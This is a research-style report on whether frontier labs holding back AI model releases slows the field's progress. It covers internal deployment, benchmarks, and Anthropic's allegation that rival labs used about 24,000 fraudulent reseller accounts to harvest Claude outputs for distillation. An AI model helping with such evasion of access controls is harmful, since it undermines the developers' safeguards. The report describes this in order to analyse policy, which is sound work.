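# Does holding back frontier AI releases slow the progress of AI capabilities?

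## What is release restraint, and what would it mean for it to slow progress?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train frontier AI models, which are at or near the highest general capability anyone has reached at the time. Each developer decides when to give outsiders access to its model, who gets it, and which abilities they can use. Release restraint is a developer's choice to delay, limit or cancel outside access to a model that it could offer.

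Developers usually justify release restraint by pointing to a danger in the particular model, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. Some people hope restraint will also slow AI development. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Withholding a finished model is an indirect way to do that, because it blocks only the last step of production while the earlier steps continue. Whether it slows progress depends on how much those earlier steps, at the same lab and at its rivals, rely on the release.

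### From training to release

Developers first pre-train a frontier model, which is a large neural network, to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing and code. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits this method with gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

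The developer then tests the model for dangerous abilities and for ways around its safeguards, sometimes with outside help. The time this takes varies widely. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had 10 business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

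While a developer holds back a model, its own staff may already be using it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) deliberately uses a wider definition, which covers any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use the same model. The wider definition suits this report better because a lab keeps using a model after releasing it.

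Internal use can also begin before training ends. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, a coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. A model can therefore help build its successor, or even itself, well before its release to customers.

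Developers often give outsiders access to a model in two steps. Under restricted access, they release it only to selected users or block some of its abilities. Under general release, anyone who accepts the terms can use the model, usually over the internet while it stays on the developer's machines. Some developers also publish the model's numerical weights for others to download, which they cannot undo.

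### Where each form of restraint acts

The forms of restraint differ in where they interrupt this sequence. A training pause is a different kind of act, included here for contrast.

| Form | Where it acts | What outsiders can use meanwhile | What can continue inside the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Before any outside access | Older models | Internal use; training of the next model |
| Staged release | Between the first outside users and everyone else | The new model, for a group that grows in steps | Internal use; training of the next model |
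| Restricted access | At the point of release, perhaps indefinitely | The new model for chosen users, or a version with some abilities blocked | Internal use; training of the next model |
| Cancellation | Before general release, permanently | Older or weaker models | Internal use, if the lab wants it; training of the next model |
| Training pause | During pre-training or reinforcement learning | Whatever is already on offer | Use of existing models; research that needs no new training |

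A lab that cancels a model's release still has the model and can use it. It can also train smaller models on the model's outputs, a technique called distillation. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected labs to do this routinely. They would train a large base model, keep it to themselves because selling it would be uneconomical and would let rivals distil it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Customers would then see a steady run of releases, but the strongest model would not be among them.

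A hold on release comes after the lab has paid for the training and obtained the capability, whereas a training pause stops the lab from obtaining more. A pause can be partial. A lab can stop one training run and continue others, or stop reinforcement learning and continue pre-training, and its researchers will keep having ideas in any case. But even a partial pause directly affects the development of the next model, while a hold on release can affect it only indirectly, such as by reducing the lab's revenue or how much a rival learns.

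### The public and the internal frontier

The public frontier is the capability of the best model that outsiders can use, and the internal frontier is the capability of the best model that exists, released or not. Some gap between them is normal because testing takes time, and release restraint widens it. The distinction is slightly less clear when access is restricted, because some outside companies can then use a model that most of the public cannot.

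During a review inside Anthropic, METR learned of three unreleased models whose training runs had finished between July and October 2026, The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Stix and colleagues expect developers to use some of the most advanced systems only internally, possibly for their whole service life. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* found a similar leaning in a small sample. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal and a fifth expected public deployment. Other participants named pressures towards openness, including the need to earn money, leaks, and a culture of boasting about capabilities.

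Which frontier matters depends on the concern. If the худ concern is criminals using a powerful model, the public frontier matters, and holding back a release may help even if development doesn't slow. The internal frontier matters more for how soon much more capable systems will exist. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as upstream of external deployment, because what a company does with its best systems today determines which systems outsiders get later, and when. On that view, progress happens at the internal frontier, and the labs choose how far behind the public frontier follows.

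### Two labs and three outcomes

Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, lead the field, and capability comes in numbered levels. In January, Alder finishes a level 5 model while Birch is still at level 4. If Alder had released the model in February, Birch would have reached level 5 in June, and Alder would have finished level 6 in September. Instead, Alder decides to hold the model until August.

In one version of what follows, the whole field is delayed. Birch would have learned a good deal from Alder's release. Its engineers would have studied what the model could do and trained on its outputs, and its managers would have used it to persuade investors. Without that help Birch arrives at level 5 in September. Alder has earned nothing from its best model and has heard nothing from users about its faults, so it finishes level 6 in December. Later levels also arrive about three months behind the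 original calendar, whichever lab builds them. (Six months of withholding has bought three months of delay; nothing guarantees that the two will match.)

Now suppose that Birch finishes level 5 in June whether or not Alder releases its own model, and puts it on sale at once. This is replacement, where a rival releases an equally capable model while the first lab holds its own back. The customers and engineers who would have gone to Alder go to Birch, and with their help Birch finishes level 6 in September. The public has waited four months for level 5, but after that the field advances at its old pace with Birch in the lead.

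In another version, restraint delays only the public frontier. Alder's staff have used the level 5 model since January to write code, run experiments and prepare training data, and they finish level 6 in September, when they would have without the delay. Outsiders see nothing new until level 5 comes out in August, and then see level 6 a month later if Alder releases it promptly. The internal frontier has not slowed, and it may even have sped up if Alder used the computers that would have served customers for research instead.

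In every version, an outside observer would see nobody selling a level 5 model until the end of May. The versions look different only after that. To tell whether the hold delayed the field or only the public frontier, the observer must know when Alder finished level 6, which Alder may not disclose. Real cases are also likely to be mixtures. A single hold could set Alder back a month, send some of its customers to Birch, and hide the rest of what happens from outsiders.

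### The comparison nobody can observe

A hold slowed progress if progress was slower than it would have been had the lab released the model. The invented case gives both timelines, but in a real case we can observe only what happened and have to infer what would have happened otherwise.

One approach is to extend the trend from before the hold and check whether later models fall below it. This works only if the earlier trend is a reliable baseline. METR, in the review of Anthropic mentioned above, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. It also cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and a low baseline makes later progress look fast. Other factors can also change the rate of progress during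 a hold. METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If automation adds more speed in a year than restraint removes, the trend line will still bend upwards, and a reader could wrongly conclude that restraint had no effect.

Another approach would compare labs that held models back with labs that did not, but this comparison has two problems. Labs withhold the models that look unusually capable or dangerous, and a lab with such a model was probably already progressing differently from other labs. A hold at one lab can also affect the others. Birch's behaviour is partly a response to Alder's hold, so it cannot show what would have happened without the hold.

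Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that most research happens within the frontier labs, which makes the rate of progress hard for outsiders to judge. But insiders can share only some of what they know. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. Even full access to the evidence would not show what would have happened if the lab had chosen differently.

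### What the yardsticks measure

Any claim about pace needs a measure of capability, and two are in wide use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model. Individual benchmarks, the standard tests of the field, stop being useful once models score near 100%, so the index joins many of them (41 in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one longer scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

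expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the results of many models on many tests. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a single value means nothing by itself. A change in the slope of capability scores over time indicates faster or slower progress.

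METR's time horizon has units that are easier to grasp. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks on which a model succeeds half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt timed software tasks, runs each AI on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI runs. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon.

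Equal distances on these scales need not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AIs barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues similarly that the ECI's intervals, like those of IQ, depend on modelling assumptions. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of task that AI can complete in real research. METR's earlier task suite also gave unreliable results above 16 hours, and its update of November 2026 added far longer and more open-ended tasks. Even so,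 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled that update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

A bigger problem for studying restraint is that both measures mainly track publicly released models. METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* it warns readers against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable systems. Epoch AI can score an unreleased model only if someone publishes enough benchmark results for it, as Anthropic did for Mythos. A withheld model usually doesn't appear in either measure until its release, so holding it back can look like a slowdown whether or not progress inside the lab has slowed.

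The estimated speed-up depends on which models are included. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, and the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR added newer, unreleased models and got 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that on public models alone, one could argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from a single jump at Mythos, but that the internal models make that argument untenable.

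## How can one lab's release change the pace of everyone else's work?

Holding back a model can slow other labs only if its release would have helped or pushed them. In the invented case of Alder and Birch, seeing Alder's release would have saved Birch three months, so a six-month hold cost Birch three months. The same arithmetic applies more generally. Suppose a rival reaches some capability L months after another lab's release, and would have needed T months from the same date without it. If the first lab holds the model back for D months, the rival arrives either when it finishes unaided or L months after the late release, whichever comes sooner. So:

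rival's delay = min(D, T − L)

Holding back a release delays the rival by at most T − L, the time that the release would have saved, however long the hold lasts. With several rivals, the limit for the field depends on the one that would arrive soonest unaided. Outsiders can often observe L, but nobody can observe T once the lab has released the model, and much of the disagreement about restraint comes from different guesses about T.

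### Showing that a method works

AI researchers have more ideas than they can test, because a serious test of a training method can use a lot of computing power. When another lab gets a striking result, they learn that one direction is worth the computing power, and their managers can move people and computers towards it. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after one had shown it was possible.

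OpenAI's o1 is the best-known recent case. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published on 12 September 2024, described a model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI also published graphs in which accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time spent thinking. It did not publish the training recipe, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training on the reasoning.

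About four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of its own. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the method in detail. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that the company had already pre-trained, and gave it questions whose answers a program could check. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. The program rewarded an answer for being correct and for following the required format, and the training software then compared that reward with the rest of the group:

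advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

The software made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Over 10,400 training steps, this raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% without any human-written examples of reasoning. DeepSeek then added training stages to make the final R1's answers more readable and more useful for general tasks.

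It is hard to say how much of this DeepSeek owed to o1. Its researchers had published the group-comparison technique in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on letting models think for longer. The method also needed a good starting model, which o1 did not supply. The researcher Kambhampati told Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, that such training can move a correct answer to first place if it is already among the model's more likely guesses. DeepSeek's starting model, V3-Base, was already more accurate than GPT-4o on the reasoning problems. This suggests that DeepSeek would have built something like R1 fairly soon even without o1.

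Epoch AI notes that several labs followed o1 within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. This could have happened because o1 redirected their research or because they were all close already. Ho reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. If the rumour is true, Anthropic was probably close to finding the method alone, and withholding o1 would have delayed Anthropic very little.

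R1 may have influenced research more than o1 did, because DeepSeek published both the method and the weights. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that R1 might have inspired almost all the work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025 up to September. This is one expert's impression, but it is consistent with how much DeepSeek disclosed. So a follower's release can also help the leaders, who read the same research and have more computing power to apply it.

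Economists have measured such spillovers in other industries. Ho cites an estimate that when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3%. This is evidence that the effect exists, though nobody can convert it into months of AI progress. Copying also takes time, because even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need a new training run, which Ho assumes would take about three months.

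Withholding a model keeps other labs from learning what is possible only if the developer also keeps its results secret. If OpenAI had withheld o1-preview but published its scores and graphs, other labs could not have tried the model, but they would still have seen evidence of what it could do.

### Copying from a model's outputs

Distillation requires access to the model, so holding back a release affects it more directly. In the strict sense, distillation means training one model on the probabilities another assigns to every possible next word. Customers of a commercial model usually see only the finished text, so a rival who wants to copy from it sends many prompts and trains a model on the answers.

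In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training their own models on the outputs of its Claude models. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it alleged that the labs bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The prompts focused on coding, the use of software tools, and reasoning. Some asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, its reasoning for an answer it had already given, which would yield the kind of reasoning text that OpenAI had tried to hide.

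Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign to copy from Claude while it was still running, and released a new Claude model before it ended. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If so, MiniMax thought the newer model was considerably more useful to copy from, and Anthropic's release date determined when it could start doing so.

Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of this. The company also has an interest, since it used the accusations to argue for export controls on advanced chips. It reported how often the labs had queried Claude but did not measure how much their models improved as a result.

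Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026) found no official statement from any of the three accused companies the day after Anthropic's accusation. Americans later accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. According to the summary in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, China's Ministry of Commerce then flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models. It also argued that distillation is common practice in both countries. Anthropic agrees that the technique itself is legitimate.

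OpenAI also complained, telling US lawmakers in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs, as Tech.co reported in *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*. DeepSeek's researchers had already told the referees of their Nature paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported. They accepted that the base model had been trained on AI-generated text from the web. Guo and colleagues write that some of the pages they collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but that they did not include these on purpose. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, could not rule out deliberate copying, but thought other labs' replications had shown that the published method worked well enough without it.

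The cleanest evidence of how much a rival could gain from distillation comes from experiments in which a lab distils a model openly. DeepSeek trained several smaller models, from Alibaba's Qwen family, on R1's outputs. A version with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) scored 72.6% on AIME, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. The training set was quite small. Ho puts it at 4 billion tokens (short fragments of text), from 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each. He estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each.

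The compute that distillation saves depends heavily on the test. When Ho compared distilled and ordinary Qwen models, distillation cut the pre-training compute needed several-fold on one set of science questions and by a factor of a hundred or more on a mathematics benchmark. Gains on a few benchmarks can exaggerate the savings, so he also looked at models that did well across many. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Ho calls this kind of evidence patchy, and he guesses from it that distillation can cut a lab's compute needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

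The gap he has in mind is roughly tenfold. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If "several-fold" means three to five, distillation would shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage to an effective two- to threefold one. That might help explain why, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by an average of only about four months in early 2026. But distillation cannot be the whole explanation, because a lab still has to build its own practice tasks and run its own reinforcement learning to get broad reasoning ability.

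Withholding a model stops outsiders from distilling it, although they can still distill older models and rivals' models. Restricted access should make distillation harder, since the lab can check who its customers are. But a lab that learns only from a stronger model's answers will struggle to overtake that model, so blocking distillation mostly slows the followers. It slows the leaders only to the extent that pressure from the followers was making them move faster.

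### Pressure from a rival's success

A release can also change how hard other labs work and what they work on. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Software developers could already pay to use models closely related to the one behind it, which came from the GPT-3.5 series, so researchers learned fairly little about what language models could do, but executives learned how many people wanted to use one. Press reports that December described a "code red" at Google, whose managers feared for the search business. Google announced a chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. In April it announced that it was merging its two main AI research groups into Google DeepMind.

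Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, a conversational model that Google had announced in 2021 but offered only to small groups of outside testers. ChatGPT's quickest effect was therefore to make Google more willing to release a model it already had, which advanced the public frontier. The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind may well have advanced the internal frontier too, but Google might have merged the groups anyway, and nobody has measured the difference.

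Three years later, it was OpenAI that raised the alarm, declaring an internal "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3, as the newsletter Transformer reported in *The problem with DeepSeek* in December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that month. A company cannot train a frontier model from scratch in a few weeks, so the alarm can have affected little more than that model's release date and final adjustments. It could plausibly have affected later models more if it moved staff to them from side projects such as web browsers, which Cloutier and colleagues say were keeping OpenAI busy in this period.

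Similar impressions are common in the industry. The investor Tunguz wrote that Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, had the entire industry redoubling its efforts to catch up. He gave no figures on research spending or staffing, and the effect of one release would be hard to separate from the growth that labs had already planned.

If this channel is important, the formula at the start of the section gives too low a limit, because it treats T as fixed. A rival worried by a release spends more on its own research, which shortens T. If holding back the release prevents that reaction, it could delay rivals by more than the time they would have saved by copying. But a rival may instead see the hold as a chance to take customers, and work harder than before.

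### Revenue that pays for compute

Frontier labs pay for computers partly with sales revenue and partly with money from investors, who consider sales when deciding whether to invest. Releasing a good model therefore helps pay for the next one. According to Ho, AI companies are not yet profitable mainly because of research costs, and most of the labs' compute spending goes to experiments.

Cloutier and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion in August 2026, almost all of it added since the general release of its coding product, Claude Code, in May 2025. This is an unaudited outside estimate that projects current sales over a year, and Anthropic had not yet earned that much in any year. Ho expected frontier labs to soon have data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each. With annual revenue of $65 billion,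 Anthropic would need nearly six months of revenue to cover a $30 billion data centre, before any other expense.

If we assume that holding back its newest model for six months would reduce a lab's sales by a tenth from that level, the lab would lose roughly $3.3 billion. Its research budget would lose less, because the lab would also spend less on serving customers. It would still sell its older models, and it could raise money by borrowing or by showing the unreleased model to investors in private.

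Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Ten of them raised financial pressure as a reason to expect public release. One, a startup founder, said that labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue. These remarks are good evidence of how people in the field see the incentives, but they don't show how much less research a lab would do if it held back a release.

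If a lab holds back a model and its customers move to a rival with an equally good one, the rival gains the revenue that the lab loses, and total spending on research may hardly change. Revenue falls across the field only when customers wait or buy less AI, which is more likely if no rival has a comparable model.

### Rivals using a released model as a tool

A lab can use another company's model in its research without copying it. When DeepSeek tested R1's safety, Guo and colleagues wrote 1,120 questions and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether each answer was safe, after checking on a sample that its judgments agreed with human ones more than 95% of the time. They also ran rival models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, through the same tests. Using GPT-4o as the judge saved a great deal of human labour, but the testing did not make R1 more capable.

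Anthropic alleges that some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. DeepSeek could use those grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. This could help in subjects like writing, where a program can't check the answer.

A released model may be most valuable to other labs for programming. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and a rival that could buy the same model might get some of the same help. In Field and colleagues' interviews, 12 of 25 participants mentioned competitive advantage as a reason to keep such models internal, and several of them said that release could speed up competitors. No lab appears to have published a measurement of how much a rival's product speeds up its own research, so the size of this effect is a matter of opinion.

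When a lab holds back a model, other labs lose only the difference between that model and the next best one available to them. DeepSeek used its own earlier models for many jobs, such as writing programs to test code and judging answers against a reference. A rival with a nearly equal model of its own loses little. But if the withheld model is far ahead and can do research tasks that no other model can, the loss may be considerable.

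### What the withholding lab gains

Holding back a release can also speed up a lab's own work if the lab uses the computers that would have served customers for research instead, as happens in one version of Alder's case. Ten of the 25 participants in the same interviews mentioned this trade-off. One argued that AI research is so valuable that "$100,000 in compute resources might be worth $1,000,000" in researchers' salaries.

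Withholding a new model could free computers for research. If a lab uses 40% of its computers to serve customers and 60% for research, and withholding the model frees a quarter of the serving capacity, research's share rises to 70%, an increase of about a sixth. These numbers are invented, and the real gain could be close to zero if customers use the older model just as heavily. Anthropic announced higher usage limits for Claude together with a deal for more computing capacity from SpaceX, which suggests that a shortage of computers had been limiting its service. The gain would come early in a hold, while the lost revenue would affect how many computers the lab could buy later. A hold might therefore speed up the lab's research at first but slow it if it lasted long enough.

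A more speculative argument concerns rivals' willingness to invest. Training a frontier model costs a great deal before it earns anything. A company thinking of entering the race has to ask whether the leader could respond by releasing something better that it already has. Let F be the cost of entry, V the profit if the newcomer's model is the best on the market, and q the chance that the leader has nothing stronger in reserve. If the newcomer earns nothing when the leader does have something stronger, entry is worthwhile only when:

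q × V > F

If entering the market costs a newcomer $10 billion and success would bring in $25 billion in profit before that cost, entry is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 40%. When the leader is known to have a much better model, the chance falls below 40% and the newcomer stays out. An unreleased model could therefore slow the field even if no customer ever uses it.

A withheld model deters a newcomer only if the newcomer believes the leader would release it if challenged. A leader that withholds a model because it is dangerous gives newcomers reason to doubt that. Its restraint may then encourage entry, since a newcomer can expect to sell the best model on the market. Deterrence also works only on developers that invest to profit from sales. A government that wants the capability for itself, or a company that plans to use its model internally, has less reason to care what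 the leader might release. So far, this kind of deterrence is only a theoretical possibility, and no frontier lab is publicly known to have stopped investing because a competitor had a stronger model in reserve.

### Announcing a model without releasing it

Labs often announce models that outsiders can't use. In late 2020, DeepMind presented results from AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, at a prediction contest called CASP14. It published the method on 15 July 2021. On the same day, a small academic team published RoseTTAFold, a similar program built knowing only the main features of DeepMind's design. On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of how well the predicted shape matches the real one, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, according to figures that Ho read off a graph. The team had no product to query and no outputs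 to train on at scale, but a public result and an outline of the design were enough for them to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy in about seven months.

We don't know how far the team would have got without the announcement. Frontier language models also take much more compute to imitate. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took nearly 3,000 times as much compute as training RoseTTAFold, which is more than most universities can get but within reach of rival labs.

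The o1 case was also partly an announcement without a release. The 74% AIME score came from the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released. The version customers could use, o1-preview, scored 45%. Other labs therefore learned from OpenAI's figures that the method could produce a better model than the one they could test.

An announcement leaves some of the channels open and closes others, and the evidence for each is of a different kind:

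| Channel | After an announcement without access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Open, and stronger if the lab describes the method | Dated imitations; nobody knows when rivals would have succeeded unaided |
| Distillation | Closed for the new model | Measured savings in open experiments; use by rivals alleged |
| Competitive pressure | Partly open; rivals keep their customers but may fear losing them | Company reactions soon after releases; effect on research not measured |
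| Revenue | Closed for sales, open for raising money | Unaudited run rates; effect of a hold not measured |
| Use as a research tool | Closed | Documented for safety tests; effect on the pace of research not measured |
| Computers freed for research | Open to the lab itself | Researchers' opinions |
| Deterrence | Open, and dependent on rivals knowing of the model | Theory only |

A lab that wants to slow its rivals as much as possible would therefore say nothing about the model, unless it hoped that an announcement would deter them. Silence is difficult for a company that needs investors and has safety findings to report, and it would leave customers and governments unaware of what the lab can do. A lab can compromise by publishing what it has learned about the dangers and leaving out the training method, as OpenAI largely did with o1, but other labs can still tell from the benchmark scores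 alone that the result is possible.

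## What happened when labs held models back between 2019 and 2023?

Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI and Google announced several models that outsiders could not use freely. Four cases are documented well enough to compare: GPT-2, GPT-3, Google's conversational models Meena and LaMDA, and GPT-4. The cases differ in how long the lab held the model back and in how much it told rivals about it. The amount disclosed seems to have mattered at least as much as the length of the delay.

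### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs after training on 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications". Its later report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), lists fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media as malicious applications.

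AI researchers usually shared their models in 2019. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) called OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 unusual and said academic language researchers reacted largely negatively. Some of them thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity.

OpenAI had trained four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. In 2019 it released the smallest in February, the next two in May and August, and the largest in November. Solaiman and colleagues describe this as a staged release from the start, but MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI adopted the idea only in May, when it revised its decision to withhold the full model. During the nine months between the first and last releases, four outside research groups studied misuse, bias and ways to detect the model's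 text.

Other developers took much less than nine months to replicate GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, and Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. None of the groups had yet published a copy of the full-size model, but two master's students at Brown University published one later that month.

*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes the students' method. The students, who had no previous experience with language models, adapted the published code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. OpenAI had not released its training data, so they rebuilt it by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, then removing duplicates and very short pages. To split text into tokens, they used the program that OpenAI had released with its small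 models. Google donated the computing time, which the students valued at about $50,000.

To judge quality, they measured perplexity, which captures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely words. Gokaslan and colleagues reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most of their test sets. They made this comparison themselves, and similar perplexity does not guarantee equally good long passages. But the result suggests that anyone determined to get a model of this kind could do so about six months after the announcement.

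OpenAI recognised that motivated people could replicate its GPT-2 results even if it withheld the larger versions, because it had already described the model and released a small version (Solaiman and colleagues). When it released the largest version in November, it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had continued the staged release to give other developers a complete example of one. It had found no strong evidence of misuse, and readers in a Cornell survey rated the largest model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already public (6.91 out of 10, against 6.72).

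The hold did influence some others. Grover's developers and the company Hugging Face also withheld their larger models for a time, and Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had replicated GPT-2, decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers. But staged releases did not always go as planned. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

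Holding back GPT-2 probably did not slow the leading labs. They had the method from the first day, and Nvidia's larger model shows that at least one company could use it right away.

### GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI never released the weights. From June 2020, selected customers could use the model through an online interface. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021. Offering access through the interface let OpenAI charge for the model and cut off anyone who misused it.

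Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) is the best account of how others caught up. Cottier studied nine models in detail and consulted about 30 experts. He estimates that OpenAI could have had the GPT-3 paper ready in January 2020, four months before it appeared and only two months after the last GPT-2 release. OpenAI must therefore have done much of the work on GPT-3 while still releasing GPT-2 in stages.

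Cottier counts a model as a replication if its developers trained it from scratch with the same design and it scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. Meta's OPT-175B was the first replication of GPT-3 to meet this standard, in May 2022, about 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. It barely qualified, scoring about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks. Users complained that it was much worse than GPT-3 in practice, and Cottier later said he would probably no longer count it as a success. A faithful public copy may therefore have taken longer than 23 months.

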